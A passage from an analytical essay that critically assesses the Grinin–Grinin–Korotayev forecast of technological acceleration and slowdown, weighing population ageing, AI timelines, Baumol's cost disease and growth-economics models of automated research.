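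That rules out one kind of circularity, but another remains possible because Grinin already saw his curve as hyperbolic when he wrote that chapter. In *The World System History Periodization and Mathematical Models of Socio-Historical Processes*, a companion chapter in the same volume, Korotayev quotes him on the curve's hyperbolic shape and sets out to test whether it is closer to a hyperbola or an exponential. Grinin also had some choice over the dates. In the 2007 article, the first farming phase ends 7,500 years ago, but the second begins 8,000 years ago. Grinin says that he rounded the dates further for his tables.

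The authors also compare their rates with Kremer's independent estimates of world population. The correlation on logarithmic scales is 0.928, which they take as support for Kremer's link between population and invention. This means that population accounts for about 86% of the variation in the rates, less than the 98% that the curve accounts for using the date alone. Almost any two quantities that rise steeply over thousands of years will correlate strongly on such scales, whether or not one causes the other.

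If the relationship held exactly, it would count against the forecast. The predicted rate rises by a factor of 3.5 between the present phase and the one that starts in 2070, but the UN expects the population to grow by only about a quarter from today's level to its peak. Population growth alone could not produce the new acceleration, so the authors need another cause.

Reviewers of their 2024 book disagree about how much can be inferred from the periodisation. Harper (2026), in *The Cybernetic Revolution*, calls the three "great periodizers" and accepts that the stable ratios allow tentative but reasonable forecasts. Harper's summary also shows that the boundaries vary within the book. The hunter-gatherer stage begins 50,000 years ago in the historical chapter but 40,000 years ago in the chapter with the calculation, a difference as long as the whole first phase.

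Komlosy (2025), in *What Could Happen in the Next One Hundred Years?*, admires the scope of the forecast but is not convinced that the Cybernetic Revolution must proceed as predicted. Komlosy notes that the authors extrapolate from their own theories of production, and that such large statistical overviews obscure individual people and single events. Public resistance, for instance, could change the pace. A change of pace is a more serious problem for the coming phases than for the ancient ones. A ten-year delay is a thousandth of the first hunter-gatherer phase, but it is as long as the entire phase that the authors expect to begin in 2070.

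## Global ageing, the expected slowdown and AI timelines

The forecast of slow, fast and then slow progress needs a cause, and the phase lengths do not supply one. The three authors find it in the ageing of the world's population, which they expect to speed technology up until about the 2070s and to slow it down afterwards. Anton Grinin (2025), in *Global Aging in the Process of the World Order Transformations*, gives the UN figures and projections:

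| Year | Share of people aged 60 and over | Same, if fertility is low | People aged 80 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 7.9% | – | 16 million |
| 2023 | 14.2% | – | 160 million |
| 2050 | 21.8% | 23.5% | 446 million |
| 2075 | 26.8% | 32.7% | 725 million |
| 2100 | 29.7% | 38.3% | 947 million |

### Why ageing would first speed technology up

Old people need more medical treatment, and an ageing country has fewer workers to provide it. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* predicts that governments will look for ways to keep older people fit for work, and that a growing, educated middle class will spend more on its health. Pension funds and health budgets would supply much of the money. Better medicine would then increase the demand, because longer lives mean more old people, higher pension costs and a greater shortage of labour. Employers would turn to robots and other self-regulating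 systems, especially in services such as elder care.

Anton Grinin extends the argument to armies. Japan missed its military recruitment target for 2023 by half, and countries short of young people have good reason to invest in drones and other unmanned weapons.

The authors expect medicine to lead the breakthrough. According to Harper, their 2024 book gives these reasons: everyone needs medicine, it is profitable, it combines easily with other technologies and it faces few structural obstacles. They compare medicine with cotton, the narrow industry in which the Industrial Revolution took off, but do not say which branch of medicine will have that role.

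Some of the best evidence for this first step comes from outside their work. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) found that countries that age faster adopt more industrial robots and develop more automation technology. They attribute this to a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do most manual production work. This supports the claim about robots, but not the larger claim that technology as a whole will accelerate, since robotics may draw money and engineers away from other research.

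### Why it would later slow technology down

The authors argue that older people want fewer new things, learn new skills more slowly and care less about advancing their careers. People with fewer children to provide for also have less reason to earn and invest. Population stops growing too, which removes what the authors regard as the most important driver of development throughout history. They make an exception for medicine, where they think older people are keener on new products than the young. Elsewhere they expect slower and more comfortable development, and an economy that no longer depends on ever-rising consumption.

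The research they cite on age and productivity is mixed. In one source, workers aged 20–40 outperform those aged 40–65, while in another, productivity peaks between 35 and 54. If the second is right, a young workforce could age for decades before its output suffered.

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev use Japan as their main example. They blame ageing for its two and a half decades of deflation and weak growth, arguing that older people prefer to save. Japan is a good test case because more than a third of its people are already over 60, a higher share than the UN expects for the whole world in 2100. But they also call Japan an example of scientific and technological development without GDP growth, which suggests that weak consumption need not stop technical progress.

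Much of Japan's slow growth also reflects a shrinking workforce. In *The Wealth of Working Nations*, Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2023) calculate that output per working-age adult grew by 31.9% in Japan between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the 29.5% in the United States. However, Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) compared US states from 1980 to 2010 in *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth, the Labor Force, and Productivity*, and found that when the share of people over 60 rose by a tenth, GDP per person was 5.5% lower. Two thirds of that loss came from slower productivity growth. So ageing can make an economy less productive, though neither study measures invention.

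The timing is harder to defend than the mechanisms. The share of people over 60 rises fastest before 2050, not after 2075. The number over 80 grows by another 220 million in the last quarter of the century, so demand for medicine should still be rising when ageing is supposed to have begun slowing technological growth. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev do not specify the level of ageing at which the harm begins to outweigh the benefit. The date seems to come from their periodisation, in which the Cybernetic Revolution ends in the 2070s.

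The first step could also undermine the second. Goldstone (2025), in *Review of 'Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging'*, asks whether new technology could give older people more mental capacity and physical strength, so that they work longer. If medicine succeeds as well as Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev expect, a person of 80 in the 2090s may learn as easily as a person of 60 does now. An old population would then slow technological growth less than we would expect from the abilities of old people today.

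### AI in the Grinins' forecast

The authors expect self-regulating systems to spread through production, medicine and everyday life from the 2030s. Most of these systems would contain AI, but some medical, biotechnological and genetic ones would work on other principles. In *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first of two articles under that title, Leonid, Anton and Igor Grinin compare AI to an engine, which many kinds of vehicle have but which does not determine what each vehicle is for.

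In the first article, the Grinins call AGI a hypothesis, say that nobody knows whether it is possible, and judge it "still far away". They also accept that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had brought AGI much closer than had recently seemed possible, and attribute this largely to enormous spending on supercomputers and staff. They give no date for AGI or superintelligence in either article, and Harper mentions none in a chapter-by-chapter account of the 2024 book. The forecast of AGI by 2027–2029 is by Korotayev, Akaev and Ilyin, not the Grinins.

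In the second article, also from 2024, they expect the pace of change in AI to rise significantly, but they consider a prediction of a tenfold rise exaggerated. They think language models may, within 10 to 20 years, have uses that nobody can yet imagine. But they think Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years is far too high, and they would consider even 1% optimistic. They expect AI to take at least several decades to replace teachers, and then only partly.

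Grinin and colleagues argue that AI is a tool and will never be an independent actor. For them, the danger comes from the governments, intelligence services and large companies that own it, and from a group of powerful owners they call "globalists", though they give little evidence for the plans they attribute to this group. They want governments to limit AI's capabilities now, because limits are easier to relax later than to impose. They also want transparent algorithms, less monopoly and tighter rules on training data.

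This belief about AI does not come from the model of technological phases, and it seems to conflict with the 2024 book. According to Harper, the book predicts that self-regulating systems will make decisions for humanity without human input. The two views are compatible if owners choose a system's purpose and leave the details to the system. But owning a system does not guarantee control of it, since a tool can do serious damage that its owner neither wanted nor knows how to stop. The Grinins accept that accidents will happen and expect safety rules to keep them rare, as with other technologies.

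### What follows for AI timelines

The year 2106 is not a forecast for AGI. The authors' curve has no variable for what AI can do. AGI could arrive in 2030 or in 2130 without altering the formula, unless someone counted its arrival as a new transition. Anything the model implies about AI takes further steps, some of which the authors never take:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Technological progress in general stays slow until the 2030s | The three authors |
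| Medicine leads the next acceleration | The three authors |
| AI is one component of self-regulating systems | The Grinins |
| AI will not speed up technology as a whole before the 2030s | Inference from the first claim |
| AGI will not arrive before the 2030s | Inference that also assumes AGI would speed up everything else at once |

The last inference is weak. An AGI built in 2028 might take years to affect hospitals, factories and farms, in which case the forecast of slow general progress until the 2030s would still be correct. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev calculate that the next phase begins in 2030, but their text allows a start as late as the early 2040s, so they could also treat AGI in 2028 as a slightly early start. They would find it harder to explain an acceleration that began with AI and reached medicine later.

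### Progress in AI and in the wider economy

Some prominent forecasters think AGI could well arrive before the acceleration that Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev expect. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how AI could take over AI research during 2027, with each generation of AI speeding up work on the next. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%.

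AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Two months later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The QMA Singularity* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his proofs.

These results count against the Grinins' view in 2024 that the current period lacked breakthroughs comparable to earlier ones. The growth in computing power, though, looks exponential rather than hyperbolic. Epoch AI (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, found that the computing power used to train leading models grew at a roughly steady rate from 2010 to 2024.

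Rapid progress in AI does not by itself mean rapid progress across the economy. Kapeliushnikov defines an economic singularity as growth that keeps accelerating, and in practice as growth of at least 20–30% a year instead of today's 2–3%. His main theoretical objection to the idea that AI will bring this about is the economist William Baumol's cost disease. When productivity in an industry rises quickly, its products become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Suppose half the economy grows by 10% a year and the other half not at all, so the total grows by 5%. If the growing half shrinks to a tenth of all spending, total growth falls to 1%, even though that part of the economy still grows by 10% a year. This happened to farming, whose productivity rose enormously and whose share of rich economies is now tiny.

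Kapeliushnikov argues that economic statistics show no signs of a singularity, relying on six tests that the economist William Nordhaus applied to US data in 2021. Near a singularity, it should be easy to replace workers with capital. Productivity growth, the amount of capital used in production, capital's share of income and the weight of information technology in the economy should all be rising. Official figures should also miss a large part of productivity growth. The data failed four of the tests and gave weak or ambiguous results on the other two, which put any singularity in the next century at the earliest.

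The tests are a better measure of general acceleration than a list of phases, but Nordhaus ran them before ChatGPT existed. Kapeliushnikov, writing in 2025, repeats Nordhaus's observation that AI had not yet made a scientific discovery. GPT-5's part in Aaronson's proof suggests this is changing. Mathematicians can check a proof by computer within days, while a new drug or factory takes years to affect GDP. AI could therefore be transforming some kinds of research well before a test based on national statistics detected it.

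### If AI replaces human inventors

The second step of the ageing argument assumes that inventors are people. If AI systems can do research, their number depends on investment in computers, and birth rates and the population's age no longer matter.

Grinin and colleagues describe how the researcher Patrick Mineault used language models to analyse 40,000 scientific articles and map the 15,000 that linked neuroscience and AI. They say that no person, department or even institute could have done this unaided. Their account implies that fewer researchers could soon do far more work, but they do not apply this to their forecast.

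An equation that Kapeliushnikov takes from growth economics shows how much this could matter:

new ideas per year = A^(1−β) × K^α × R^(1−α)

Here A is the stock of existing ideas, K is capital, including AI systems, and R is the number of human researchers. The share of research tasks that machines perform is α, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g. Let population and researchers grow at a rate n, and let capital grow in step with the economy, at g + n. For g to stay constant, the three effects must cancel out:

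−βg + α(g + n) + (1 − α)n = 0

which simplifies to

g = n/(β − α)

If population grows by 1% a year and β is 0.66, the stock of ideas grows by 1.5% a year without automation. It grows by 3% if machines do a third of research tasks and by 10% if they do 56%. At 66%, the automated share α equals β, so no steady rate exists and growth keeps accelerating. If population stops growing while α is still below β, the steady growth rate is zero. Economists therefore also have a model of a slowdown like the one Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev expect, but it is based on the number of people rather than their age, and enough automation would remove the slowdown.

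How much automation is enough depends on β, which may be much larger than 0.66. Kapeliushnikov cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that each doubling of the stock of ideas halves the flow of new ones. Taken literally, this estimate implies that β equals 2. Since α cannot exceed 1, even fully automated research would then only double the growth rate, from n/2 to n. This limit applies as long as people are needed to produce ordinary goods. If AI replaced them too, capital could multiply much faster and growth could become explosive.

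Bottlenecks provide another reply to the objection. If research requires many different tasks, the slowest one limits overall progress, however fast the others become. AI might propose a treatment for ageing in an afternoon, but testing whether it lengthens lives would take years. Medicine is therefore unlikely to accelerate the most, even if demand for it is strongest. Adoption also takes time. Electrification took about 70 years in developed countries, Kapeliushnikov notes, and would have to take seven if everything moved ten times faster. The Grinins make the argument about adoption in their forecasts for jobs and schools, but not the one about experiments.

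The authors rely more on weak demand in old societies. Weak demand would reduce sales of new consumer goods, but it is less likely to hold back AI research, because ageing countries are short of workers and, as the first step of the authors' own argument says, this increases demand for automation. Kapeliushnikov makes a stronger version of the demand argument, in which people go on preferring human carers, teachers and priests even when machines could do the work. As a population ages, care takes up more of the economy, and its slow productivity growth lowers productivity growth overall. The authors expect robots to do much of this work. Goldstone warns that robotic care might be cheaper but dehumanising, and if many old people agree, this slowing effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, will be worse in an older world.

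Politics could also slow AI. Kapeliushnikov predicts that workers and business owners who stand to lose will press governments to block new technology. The Grinins recommend restrictions but do not predict that these will succeed, and they expect states and large companies to keep pushing AI forward. The closest they come to such a forecast is a scenario of "global conservatism" in Anton Grinin's essay, in which the rejection of growth spreads from old countries to young ones. In another scenario, competition for power forces ageing countries to become more active instead.

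Bottlenecks and slow adoption could delay an AI-led acceleration by decades, but it could still happen before 2106. A lasting slowdown around that date would need a more permanent cause. If machines can invent by then, a shortage of young inventors will not cause one, and Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev would have to show that people no longer want new technology or that governments will not allow it.
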